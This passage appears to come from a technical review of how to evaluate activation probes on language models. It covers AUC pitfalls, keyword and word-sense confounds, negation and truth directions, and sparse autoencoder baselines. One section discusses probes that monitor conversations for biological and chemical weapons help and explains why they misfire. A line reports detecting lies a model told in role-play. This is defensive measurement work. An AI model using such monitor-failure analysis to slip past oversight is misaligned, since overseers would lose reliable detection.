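AUC ignores the threshold, which is why the soup example could have a perfect ranking and a false positive rate of 100%. Similarly, when Tsatsos moved the probes to the DeepSeek versions, their OR-Bench AUCs changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, but the share of harmless alarming prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. Fixing the threshold in advance did not work either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which generally got lower scores.

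A well-chosen threshold doesn't remove the problem either, because the scores of the two classes still overlap considerably at an AUC of 0.90. If each class's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best balanced threshold flags 18% of the negatives and misses 18% of the positives. A threshold that flags only 1% of the negatives catches about 30% of the positives.

A high overall AUC can also hide a sense on which the probe does badly. If the negatives fall into groups, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each group, weighted by group size:

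overall AUC = (share of group 1 × AUC against group 1) + (share of group 2 × AUC against group 2) + …

The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.669 against alarming but harmless prompts and at least 0.944 against ordinary instructions. If a test set's negatives were 95% ordinary and 5% alarming, the probe's overall AUC would be at least 0.93, and it would flag fewer than 3% of all negatives at the default threshold. That rate looks acceptable even though about two thirds of the false alarms would come from the alarming 5%, and people who regularly write such prompts would have more than a third of them flagged.

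### Harmless questions about biology

People who work in biology often write such prompts. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that monitor conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons. These probes raised false alarms over technical terms in harmless text, including a request for help naming a fictional disease after Ebola. "Ebola" still refers to the virus in that request and the writer's purpose is what differs, so this is not strictly polysemy. But a probe that relies on the word can raise a false alarm in either case.

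He and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the way the probes combine token scores. A monitor must score every token, but the training label covers the whole exchange, so training needs a rule for combining the scores. A common rule is a softmax average, which weights each token by the exponential of its score. Suppose that, in a text of 100 tokens, one technical term scores 5 and every other token scores −2. The plain average is −1.93, but the softmax average is 4.42 because the technical term receives 92% of the weight.

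Their alternative first averages the scores over each run of 16 tokens. During training it then takes the mean of the eight highest-scoring runs and penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. In the example, every run that contains the technical term averages −1.56, so the text stays below zero. Because the runs overlap, a single token with a high enough score could raise all eight, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

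A comparison with an earlier method supports this explanation. The earlier method used the same 16-token averages but gave more weight to the highest ones through a softmax. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the full change raised the ordinary AUC only from 0.974 to 0.982, but it raised a version of AUC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.65 to 0.82. Most of that gain came from the new averaging rule, without the penalty. Even with an ordinary AUC of 0.974, the earlier method therefore had much room to improve at the low false positive rates that a deployed monitor needs.

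The combining rule is only part of the cause. He and colleagues also generated harmless prompts that placed 64 biological terms in 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and questions about word origins. They kept the 448 that a second model rated as clearly innocent, which probably made the test easier. Every probe still had a lower AUC than on the ordinary biology tests, and so did a fine-tuned language model that doesn't combine token scores in this way. Most probes, including the new one, also flagged requests for advice on the game *Plague Inc.*, in which players spread a simulated disease.

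### Checking a probe sense by sense

An evaluator can start by listing the senses of each keyword, using a dictionary for the general ones and reading a few hundred matches from the texts in question to find local uses such as "cold call" or "cold case". The biology results suggest also listing harmless uses of the same sense, such as those in fiction, games and history.

The next step is to collect texts for each sense and have people label them. A random sample of matches will consist mostly of the most common sense, so rarer ones need a targeted search. It is better to search for several contexts per sense. Searching only for "cold soup" would make the test too easy, because the probe could rely on "soup". With 100 texts for one harmless sense, an observed false positive rate of 35% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 45%. With 30 texts and no false positives, the true rate could still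 be around 10%.

The evaluator then computes the within-keyword AUC, which is the AUC against concept labels on texts that all contain the keyword. A keyword counter gives all of these texts the same score, so its within-keyword AUC is exactly 0.5. Each keyword needs a separate AUC. If the test pools texts containing "flu", which nearly always means an illness, with texts containing "cold", which often doesn't, a probe can get an AUC above 0.5 by scoring the "flu" texts higher, without using context.

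Studies that report this AUC should also give the false positive rate for each harmless sense, at a threshold fixed on separate data. The table shows invented results for an illness probe at three layers of a 32-layer model, with thresholds that catch 90% of the illness texts. The within-keyword AUC uses equal numbers of texts for the two harmless senses.

| Layer | AUC, negatives without "cold" | Within-keyword AUC for "cold" | False positives: low temperature | False positives: unfriendly manner |
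|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 87% | 87% |
| 14 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 15% | 63% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 30% | 68% |

The ordinary AUC barely differs between layers. The within-keyword AUC shows that at layer 2 the probe does little more than detect the keyword. Layer 14 is much better, but its within-keyword AUC of 0.85 averages a good result for temperature with a poor one for unfriendliness, so the training set needs more texts such as "a cold reply".

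How the probe pools tokens affects its results in the early layers. If it averages over the whole text, the starting vectors of words like "soup" contribute to the average, so the within-keyword AUC can exceed 0.5 before the model has processed any context. The AUC at the input is then a baseline for the later layers.

When the within-keyword AUC is poor at every layer, the evaluator can train a new probe on texts labelled by sense and test it on held-out texts. If the new probe separates the senses, the activations contained the distinction but the original probe did not use it. If it doesn't, the evaluator should try other token positions before concluding that the model does not distinguish the senses.

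## Negation in the labels and in the activations

In the clinic example, 20 of the 50 false positives come from negated keywords, as in "no fever". Whether these are errors depends on the study's target, which could be a mention of fever, an assertion that the patient has a fever, or a negation.

| Text | Mentions fever | Asserts fever | Contains a negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High fever since Sunday" | yes | yes | no |
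| "No fever" | yes | no | yes |
| "The fever has not gone down" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Sore knee after a fall" | no | no | no |
| "Did not sleep" | no | no | yes |

Keyword labels are good labels for mentions, but if the target is assertion, they are wrong for "No fever" and the researcher has to correct them. The data must also include enough texts like "No fever", because otherwise mention and assertion coincide and a high AUC can't show which of them the probe detects. Enough texts like "The fever has not gone down" are needed too, or a probe can score higher by treating every "no" and "not" as a sign that there is no fever.

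### How a negation rule relabels texts

Doctors often record symptoms that a patient doesn't have, so negation is a familiar problem in medical text processing. A common solution is NegEx, a set of rules that Chapman and colleagues published in 2001. Sved and Lu (2026), in *SHIFAMIND*, used a version of it to label hospital discharge summaries for 160 clinical concepts, such as fever and diabetes. It works as follows:

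1. Find every occurrence of the concept's keyword.
2. Around each occurrence, take up to six tokens on either side, stopping early at the end of the sentence or at a word such as "but" or "however".
3. Look in this window for a negation. Some phrases negate what follows ("no", "denies", "without") and others negate what comes before ("was ruled out"). A third list contains phrases such as "not only" and "no increase", which look like negations of the keyword but are not.
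4. Label the concept as present if at least one occurrence is not negated.

In "denies fever or cough but has a headache", the word "denies" negates "fever" and "cough". The window around "headache" stops at "but", so headache counts as present.

On a sample of 5,000 notes, plain keyword matching marked concepts as present 137,602 times. The negation rules reduced this to 122,762, removing 10.8% of the positive labels, or about three per note. Sved and Lu call these labels "activations", but they are unrelated to a model's internal activations.

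This percentage is the share of keyword labels that the negation rules removed, not the share that were wrong. Sved and Lu had no expert annotations to check against, and they acknowledge that some label noise remains, so some of the removed labels may have been right and some of the remaining ones wrong. The percentage also depends on the vocabulary, which includes words such as "cardiac" and "surgery" that doctors probably negate less often than "fever". A concept loses its label only if the rules negate every occurrence in the note, so the share of negated mentions is probably higher than 10.8%.

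A keyword counter still gets a high AUC after the labels are corrected for negation. If a perfect negation rule relabels the 20 negated notes in the clinic example, there are 380 positive labels, all on notes with a keyword, and 620 negative labels, 20 of them on notes with a keyword. The keyword counter's AUC against these labels is ½(1 + 1 − 20/620) = 0.98. The concept reader, which classifies every patient correctly, improves only from 0.81 to 0.84, because the keyword list still misses 150 ill patients and confuses word senses. The same calculation for the discharge summaries, pooled over all 800,000 combinations of note and concept, gives a keyword counter an AUC of 0.99 against the corrected labels. Negated mentions are too small a share of the negatives to change the overall AUC much, so a researcher has to test them separately.

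### What the rules miss

A fixed window is only a rough approximation of negation scope, the part of the sentence whose meaning the negation reverses. Applied as described above, the rules would probably get all of these invented examples wrong:

| Text | Label from the rules | Correct label | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain, shortness of breath, nausea, vomiting or fever" | fever | no fever | "Denies" is more than six tokens away |
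| "No cough, fever since Monday" | no fever | fever | The scope of "no" ends at the comma |
| "Has not recovered from flu" | no flu | flu | "Not" reverses "recovered" |
| "Return if fever develops" | fever | no fever | The fever is hypothetical |
| "Wife has flu" | flu | no flu | The flu is someone else's |

A longer window would fix the first example but make errors like the second more common. The last two contain no negation, so even a perfect scope detector would leave them wrong. A term can be "not negated" without being "asserted of this patient".

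Negation can also be part of a word, as in "unwilling", or be expressed by an antonym. Rules that search for separate negation words miss these cases unless someone lists them. An audit of the labels should therefore sample both the texts whose labels the rules changed and the keyword matches whose labels they left unchanged.

### Negation as a target in its own right

A probe for whether a sentence contains a negation is easy to train but hard to interpret. If every negated sentence in the data contains "not" and no other sentence does, a search for "not" has an AUC of 1, which no probe can exceed. Showing that the model represents negation itself, rather than just the word "not", therefore requires evidence beyond the probe's AUC on this data.

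Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, provide such evidence from six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in polarity (whether the sentence is affirmative or negated), such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They used the average difference between the activations of the two versions as a direction for negation. They then asked the models to translate new sentences, and either added the direction to the source sentence's activations or subtracted it. They counted a translation as a success only if it changed polarity, kept the rest of the content and was in the right language.

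For English sentences, adding the direction negated 87% to 99% of the translations, depending on the model, and subtracting it removed the negation from 77% to 95%. Random directions usually had no effect. The direction from English also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences, though less reliably in some models. These languages use different words for "not", so the direction can't simply encode the English word. Subtracting the direction also reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 cases where a model had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling".

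It is less clear how a model computes negation. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced GPT-2 Small's response to negation mainly to a few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads shifted the model's predictions in one direction on the paper's template sentences and slightly in the opposite direction on sentence pairs from an outside source. Findings from templates may therefore not hold for ordinary text, even for a small model.

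Even if a model represents negation, a probe for another concept may not reflect it. The probe has one fixed direction, so whether its score responds correctly to "not" depends on how the model combines negation with that concept.

### Two directions for truth

Researchers have studied this combination most closely with truth probes, which are meant to separate true statements from false ones. Negation is a natural test for these probes because it reverses the truth of a statement. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and inserting "not" makes it false.

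Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the home countries of inventors. They negated each statement by inserting "not" and took the last token's activation at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They describe the activation of a statement approximately as

h = m + t·G + t·p·P

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector m is the average activation for the statement's topic and polarity, so it includes any constant shift that the word "not" causes. Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions, G and P, by least squares.

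The general truth direction, G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. P also points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. The product t·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so it is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". One can therefore read P as marking whether Paris is in France, regardless of what the sentence claims.

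Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on topics they had not used to estimate the directions. The AUC along G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUC along P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

### What happens to a probe trained on affirmative statements

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on affirmative statements only, using the difference of class means. With p = +1, the activation is

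h = m + t(G + P)

The average true statement and the average false statement then differ by 2(G + P), so the probe's weights w point along G + P. For a negated statement, p = −1 and the activation is m + t(G − P), where m is now the average for negated statements. Its score is

w·h = w·m + t(G + P)·(G − P) = w·m + t(|G|² − |P|²)

The two terms with G·P cancel, so this holds whether or not G and P are at right angles. The first term is the same for every negated statement on the topic, so their ranking depends on which vector is longer. If G is longer, true negated statements score higher than false ones, as they should. If the two are equally long, the truth of a negated statement has no effect on its score. If P is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones.

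To compute AUCs, we assume that G and P are at right angles and that the activations are normally distributed around these averages, with variance 1 in every direction. The table keeps |G|² + |P|² at 4 and changes only the split between them. The last column is for a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so the P terms cancel in the class means and w points along G.

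| Squared length of G | Squared length of P | Trained on affirmative: AUC on affirmative | Trained on affirmative: AUC on negated | Trained on both: AUC on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The AUC on affirmative statements is the same in every row, so it does not indicate how well a probe will rank negated statements. Training on both polarities produces a probe that works for both, as long as G is not too short. When G is zero, no linear probe can do this, because any direction that ranks the affirmative statements correctly ranks the negated ones in reverse. The activations still contain the information, and a classifier could use it by first determining the polarity and then applying the matching direction.

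Logistic regression may choose a direction other than G + P, and real activations don't vary equally in all directions. The formula is therefore a better guide to when a probe will fail than to its exact score.

### Following the two directions through the layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained logistic probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

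They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. If the directions are at right angles, each one's share is proportional to its squared length, so one can compare the shares with the formula.

| Layer | Share explained by G | Share explained by P | Predicted AUC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | close to 0 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | close to 0.5 |
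| 16 | larger than P's | falling | above 0.5 |

The prediction for layer 7 matches the reversed ranking in layers 4 to 10, and the crossover near layer 12 fits the later recovery. At the toy calculation's noise level, the shares at layer 7 would give an AUC of 0.05. This is good support for the two-direction model, because the model explains why the ranking reverses as well as why the probe fails.

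Poulis and colleagues are slightly misleading when they say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. A probe that captured only polarity would give all negated statements about the same score, so its AUC among them would be 0.5, not close to 0. It is more accurate to say that the early layers already represent that Paris belongs with France but have not yet combined this with the "not".

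The layer results also limit what Bürger and colleagues can claim. They chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group. In the closely related model that Poulis and colleagues studied, layer 12 is where G and P are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a stage of the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. An early-layer probe like theirs can classify affirmative statements perfectly and still label negated ones backwards.

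### Is the probe or the model at fault?

The debate began in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated statements and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in data like its training set. Marks and Tegmark then found that linear probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements transfer to new topics, while probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

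In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is mainly in the model. They trained four kinds of probe, three linear and one small neural network, on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if its AUC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with an AUC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
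| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough and that weaker models represent truth inconsistently across negation.

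The comparison between models is informative, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the probes. All four kinds were trained only on affirmative statements, for which t and t·p are always equal. None of them therefore had data that could separate G from P, and using a more flexible probe would not fix this.

Counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success is also too lenient. The smallest topic has 164 statements, and if half of them are true, a useless probe would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of tests. This method also puts AUCs of 0.05 and 0.49 in the same failure category, although only 0.05 is a clear reversal.

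The choice of layer also matters. Bao and colleagues tested only one layer per model, layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. If G and P are about equally strong there, small differences between topics could determine which side of 0.5 each topic falls on, so a four-to-two split is unsurprising. Poulis and colleagues found that the same kind of probe recovered a few layers later in the instruct version, so a failure at layer 12 is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

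The two-direction model suggests that both sides are partly right. The language model determines how long G and P are at each layer, and the training data determine whether a probe can tell them apart. To find out which caused a particular failure, one can train a new probe on both polarities at the same layer. If it does well on both, the problem was the original probe's training data. If it fails, G may be too short at that layer, and the next step is to try other layers.

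A model's own answers can fail on negation in a similar way. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers in six base models and the assistants made by training them further. One test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements about cities. Probes trained on such statements told true from false with perfect or near-perfect scores in every model. Several base models still answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, but further training fixed this. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 answered perfectly without it.

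In these models, the information was therefore available before the further training, and much of the change was in how the model used it to answer. When Laubrock exchanged activations between the two versions of a model, the repair from the middle layers onwards came from the tokens after the statement. In lower layers, the activations of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. So further training did more than teach the model to report an unchanged representation.

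Another of Laubrock's experiments shows that narrow training data can reverse a model's answers as well as a probe's scores. He fine-tuned a base model on a mixture that included about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some by humans and some by AI. The model became better at recognising AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it tended to rate human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than those by AI. On those messages, its answers followed the scores of a probe he had trained on news texts.

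### Negation is only one test of a truth probe

A probe that handles "not" can still fail on other kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also worked well for statements joined by "and" or "or", and for German translations. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on an easier two-city version, which doesn't require counting, reached only 0.57.

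They also found that probes trained on bare statements could lose much of their accuracy when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. A result on negation therefore applies to the prompt format used to obtain it, and an evaluator should use the same format for affirmative and negated statements.

### Testing a probe on both polarities

The first step is to choose what the probe should detect. For a truth probe, each topic needs four groups of statements: true affirmative, true negated, false affirmative and false negated. For a probe that detects asserted illness, the four groups are texts about ill and healthy patients, each with and without a negation. "The fever has not gone down" and "no fever" both contain a negation, but only the first describes an ill patient. The four groups should be the same size in the training set, so that a negation doesn't predict the label.

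The affirmative and negated versions of a statement should both be in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise, the training data may contain "Paris is in France" while the test data contains its negation, with the opposite label. Bürger and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole topics. The negated texts should also include forms such as "denies", "never" and "unwilling", not just inserted "not", since a probe may work on one form and fail on another.

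The evaluator then reports separate AUCs for the affirmative and negated texts, because a single AUC for the whole test set can hide a complete reversal on the negated ones. Suppose that 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones are negated, and that a probe has an AUC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. Of all the pairs of one true and one false statement, 81% contain two affirmative statements, which the probe always ranks correctly, and 1% contain two negated statements, which it always ranks wrongly. The remaining 18% contain one of each. If the probe separates both polarities equally widely, it ranks half of these mixed pairs correctly, and the overall AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

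Separate AUCs for affirmative and negated statements don't show whether one threshold works for both. Bürger and colleagues found that the two needed slightly different thresholds even along G, so their method adds a second direction for polarity. On new topics, it classified 93.9% of statements correctly, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression trained on both polarities. Their method was better at detecting lies the model told in role-play (93.8% against 79%), although that test had only 104 responses. A study that reports error rates should give them for each polarity at one fixed threshold.

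If the AUC on negated texts is well below 0.5, the evaluator should report it unchanged. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the AUC on negated texts but lower it on affirmative ones. The evaluator should instead retrain the probe on both kinds of text and repeat the test on new texts, layer by layer. If the negated texts include 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a probe that ranks them at random will have an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, so an AUC of 0.10 is clear evidence of a reversal but 0.45 is not.

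## How separable the concept was before anything was changed

Suppose a study fine-tunes a language model on medical text, trains an illness probe on the new activations, and credits the fine-tuning for the probe's AUC of 0.97. That claim needs a comparison with a probe trained on the unmodified activations. If that probe also reaches 0.97, the fine-tuning did not improve separability, and if it reaches 0.98, the fine-tuning slightly reduced it. Studies that add a sparse autoencoder, or train a concept layer with one unit per named concept, need the same comparison.

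### A fair comparison with the unmodified activations

The two probes should differ only in the activations they read.

| Keep equal | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Texts, labels and splits | An easier test set looks like a better method |
| Layer rule | The method gets the best of 32 layers and the baseline gets one |
| Pooling | An average over all tokens competes with the last token |
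| Regularisation | The baseline keeps a default penalty that suits it badly |
| Tuning effort | The side with more attempts has more chances to be lucky |
| Labelled data | The method has learned from labels that the baseline never received |

When two probes are compared, the layer and regularisation strength for each should be chosen from the same range using the same validation data, but the chosen values can differ. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that the best regularisation strength differed by a factor of 100 between raw activations and autoencoder features. Using one value for both would have put one probe at a disadvantage.

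Training a new probe on each model tests whether fine-tuning has made the concept easier to separate, and applying the original probe unchanged tests whether the old direction still works. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the concept is now represented in a different direction but isn't necessarily easier to separate. Tsatsos used both tests on the later models. He entered the prompts as raw text without a chat template, so that the original and further-trained models received exactly the same tokens.

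The study should report the difference in AUC together with the gap between the baseline AUC and 1. Going from 0.96 to 0.97 closes a quarter of the gap, because the share of misranked pairs falls from 4% to 3%. Going from 0.70 to 0.97 closes 90% of it. With a baseline of 0.995, the gap is so small that the share closed depends mostly on noise. A small difference in AUC also needs its own confidence interval.

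### A method tested on the labels that trained it

The comparison also fails if the method was trained on the same keyword list used to label the test set. In the example of the 1,000 clinic notes, suppose the probe on the unmodified activations uses both the keywords and the rest of the text. It gives its highest score to the 350 notes that contain a keyword and describe ill patients, and its lowest to the 450 notes that contain no keyword and describe healthy patients. The other 200 notes all get the same score in between. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on the keyword labels until its probe reproduces those labels exactly.

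| | AUC against keyword labels | AUC against concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.800 |

The study would report that fine-tuning removed the last errors, when it has made the probe much worse at finding ill patients. As before, only concept labels reveal the damage, even when the probe is tested on held-out notes.

Even with good labels, the comparison can be unfair, though this is a milder problem than bad labels. If a concept layer has learned from 50,000 labelled texts and the final probes train on another 1,000, the raw-activation probe should train on all 51,000. Otherwise the comparison measures the benefit of 50,000 extra labels.

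### Why a perfect fit to the training texts is uninformative

In *POOLBENCH*, a benchmark of ways to pool token activations, Agarwal (2026) trained probes on about 700 positive and 700 negative passages for most concepts. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe on them can perfectly fit any labels for 1,400 passages, even random ones.

Requiring a score of exactly +1 on every positive passage and −1 on every negative one gives 1,400 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns (the probe's weights and the constant b). These equations have a solution for any labels if the activations are in general position. For so few activations, this means that none lies on the flat surface through the others.

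In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula that also covers larger sets. Of the 2^N ways to label N points in general position in d dimensions, a flat boundary can produce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In a plane, d is 2. For three points the formula gives 8, which is every labelling. For four points it gives 14 of 16, and if the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that pair opposite corners. For six points it gives 32 of 64.

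Dividing the formula by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability that N−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. With 4,096 dimensions, every labelling of up to 4,097 points is separable, as are half of the labellings of 8,194 points. The fraction falls abruptly around there, from about 98% at 8,000 points to less than one in 100,000 at 8,600.

The assumption fails when activations are identical. Models such as Llama start every text with the same special token, so its activation is always the same, and Agarwal's probes on the first token therefore had an AUC of 0.50. Activations can also lie so close to a lower-dimensional surface that separating them perfectly requires very large weights, which a penalty on large weights prevents. But whether the training fit is perfect depends mainly on the number of texts, the number of dimensions and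 the penalty.

A probe trained on random labels has an AUC of about 0.5 on new texts, however well it fitted its training texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on randomised labels and found that they classified about 50% of the original test set correctly at every layer of every model. Random labels have to give this result on average, so it confirms little more than that the test set was properly separate from the training set.

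A perfect training fit is even easier to get with methods that widen the activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can turn 4,096 coordinates into 131,000 or a million features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) calls a fit on the whole dictionary of features degenerate at such widths. The usual remedy is to select a few features using the training texts and fit the probe only to those.

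### Embedding layers and random networks

A model's unmodified activations are themselves the product of training, so a high baseline AUC leaves open how much of the work the model did. The embedding layer, which supplies the starting vectors, gives one lower reference point. Averaging the starting vectors e₁, …, e_T of a text and applying a linear probe gives

w·(e₁ + … + e_T)/T = (w·e₁ + … + w·e_T)/T

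Each token thus has a fixed weight, and a text's score is the average weight of its tokens. This is effectively a word-counting classifier, so its AUC measures how well the task can be done using vocabulary alone.

Abdelwahab and colleagues found that this can be a lot. Their texts imply a concept such as ambition in one to three sentences. Each positive text is paired with a negative one that imitates the same sentence from an old book, so sentence structure doesn't reveal the label. The table gives accuracies for ambition in Llama-3-8B. The classes are balanced, so guessing gives 50%.

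| Activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token, embedding layer | about 50% |
| Average over tokens, embedding layer | 87% |
| Last token, layer 1 | 81% |
| Last token, layer 15 | 91% |
| Last token, layer 32 | 92% |

The averaged starting vectors already reach 87%, so someone who looked only at the last token, where the figure rises from 50% to 92%, could credit too much of that rise to the model's processing. One pair shows how the starting vectors can already differ. The positive text is "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and the negative text is "I need the followers to see this". Matching the structure still left "aim" and "reach" only in the positive text.

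Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that word counting stops working in longer texts. They wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences in which only the two sentences between paragraphs imply the concept. The output of a last-token probe at layer 13 rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe on the running average did not show this pattern. The second result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the running average also came from layer 13, after the model had processed the context. It must have failed because 30 irrelevant sentences diluted the two relevant ones. Averaging the starting vectors over just the current sentence would be a fairer baseline, and it might track the concept quite well.

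Another baseline is the same architecture without the training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the language model BERT with 100 copies that have fixed embeddings and random weights in the later layers. Random layers transform their input but don't erase it, so a probe can still recover much of the information in the words. The paper focuses on how far the trained model exceeds these copies rather than how far it exceeds guessing. Using 100 copies also shows how much the baseline varies by chance.

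In one of its experiments, on geographical location, a linear probe could already read location from the starting embeddings. Random layers made the readout worse, and by the last layer it explained about 38% of the variance. The trained layers improved it slightly, and their result at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. That shows the difference is real but not that it is large, because the copies may vary very little. The random network was also an easier baseline to beat here than the embeddings, so studies should report both when possible.

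### Sparse autoencoders against raw activations

Kantamneni and colleagues made the most thorough comparison between a method and the activations it starts from. They hoped that autoencoder features would help probes when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, if each feature represented something close to one concept. Their main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,024 training texts per dataset. On the raw activations, they tried five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten settings each. For the autoencoder, they ranked the features by the difference between their averages on positive and negative training texts, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression.

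Their evaluation simulates a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each dataset, it selects the method with the best validation AUC and records that method's test AUC, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. It selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, which was enough to cause the slight fall in the average score mentioned earlier. Adding a method can lower the test score because, when several candidates are similar, the one with the best validation score often wins by chance.

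Autoencoder probes did no better under harder conditions. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose them on as many as 40 datasets but gained nothing on average. Plain logistic regression also did better on average when labels were randomly flipped, and on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example through translation. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the raw-activation probes did best there, which favours the baselines.

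Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones, using a single dataset and taking each feature's maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with this kind of pooling, then also gave the raw activations a better pooling rule by using an attention-pooled probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

| Autoencoder probe | Raw-activation probe | Datasets where the autoencoder wins |
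|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. The numbers are small, though, as the percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets. The paper, however, describes a sample of 60 for the pooled probes.

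Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion with a version of ChatGPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens, then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, and tested probes on content moderation, the correctness of answers and film reviews. Max-pooled autoencoder features did better than raw activations. But the raw-activation probes used either the last token or the maximum of each coordinate, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that the coordinate maximum works poorly. The result is therefore compatible with the second row of the table and has no bearing on the third. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against attributing the whole disagreement in the literature to pooling, because the studies also differ in features, classifiers and baselines.

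In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) defend the idea of sparse features but argue that current autoencoders learn the wrong ones. They tested an optimisation procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of features separately for each input. In simulations where they knew the true features, it recovered new combinations almost perfectly, but it failed when it used the directions an autoencoder had learned. On real models, they learned the directions differently and then optimised for each input, which beat raw-activation probes on the small Pythia-70M. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, they claim this method beat one type of autoencoder on all eight datasets, which is a weaker result because autoencoders are easier to beat than raw-activation probes.

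### What to measure when the baseline is near 1

If the unmodified activations already give an AUC of 0.99, a method can still be useful in ways that a full probe's AUC can't measure.

One option is to restrict the probe to a single feature. If a method learned its features without labels, finding one that matches the concept counts in the method's favor. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) runs this test on the 113 datasets with the best one or five features, selected using only the training texts. Suitable baselines include the best single coordinate of the raw activations and randomly chosen features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes probes on 20 random features and on the raw activations, with and without the direction in which those activations vary most.

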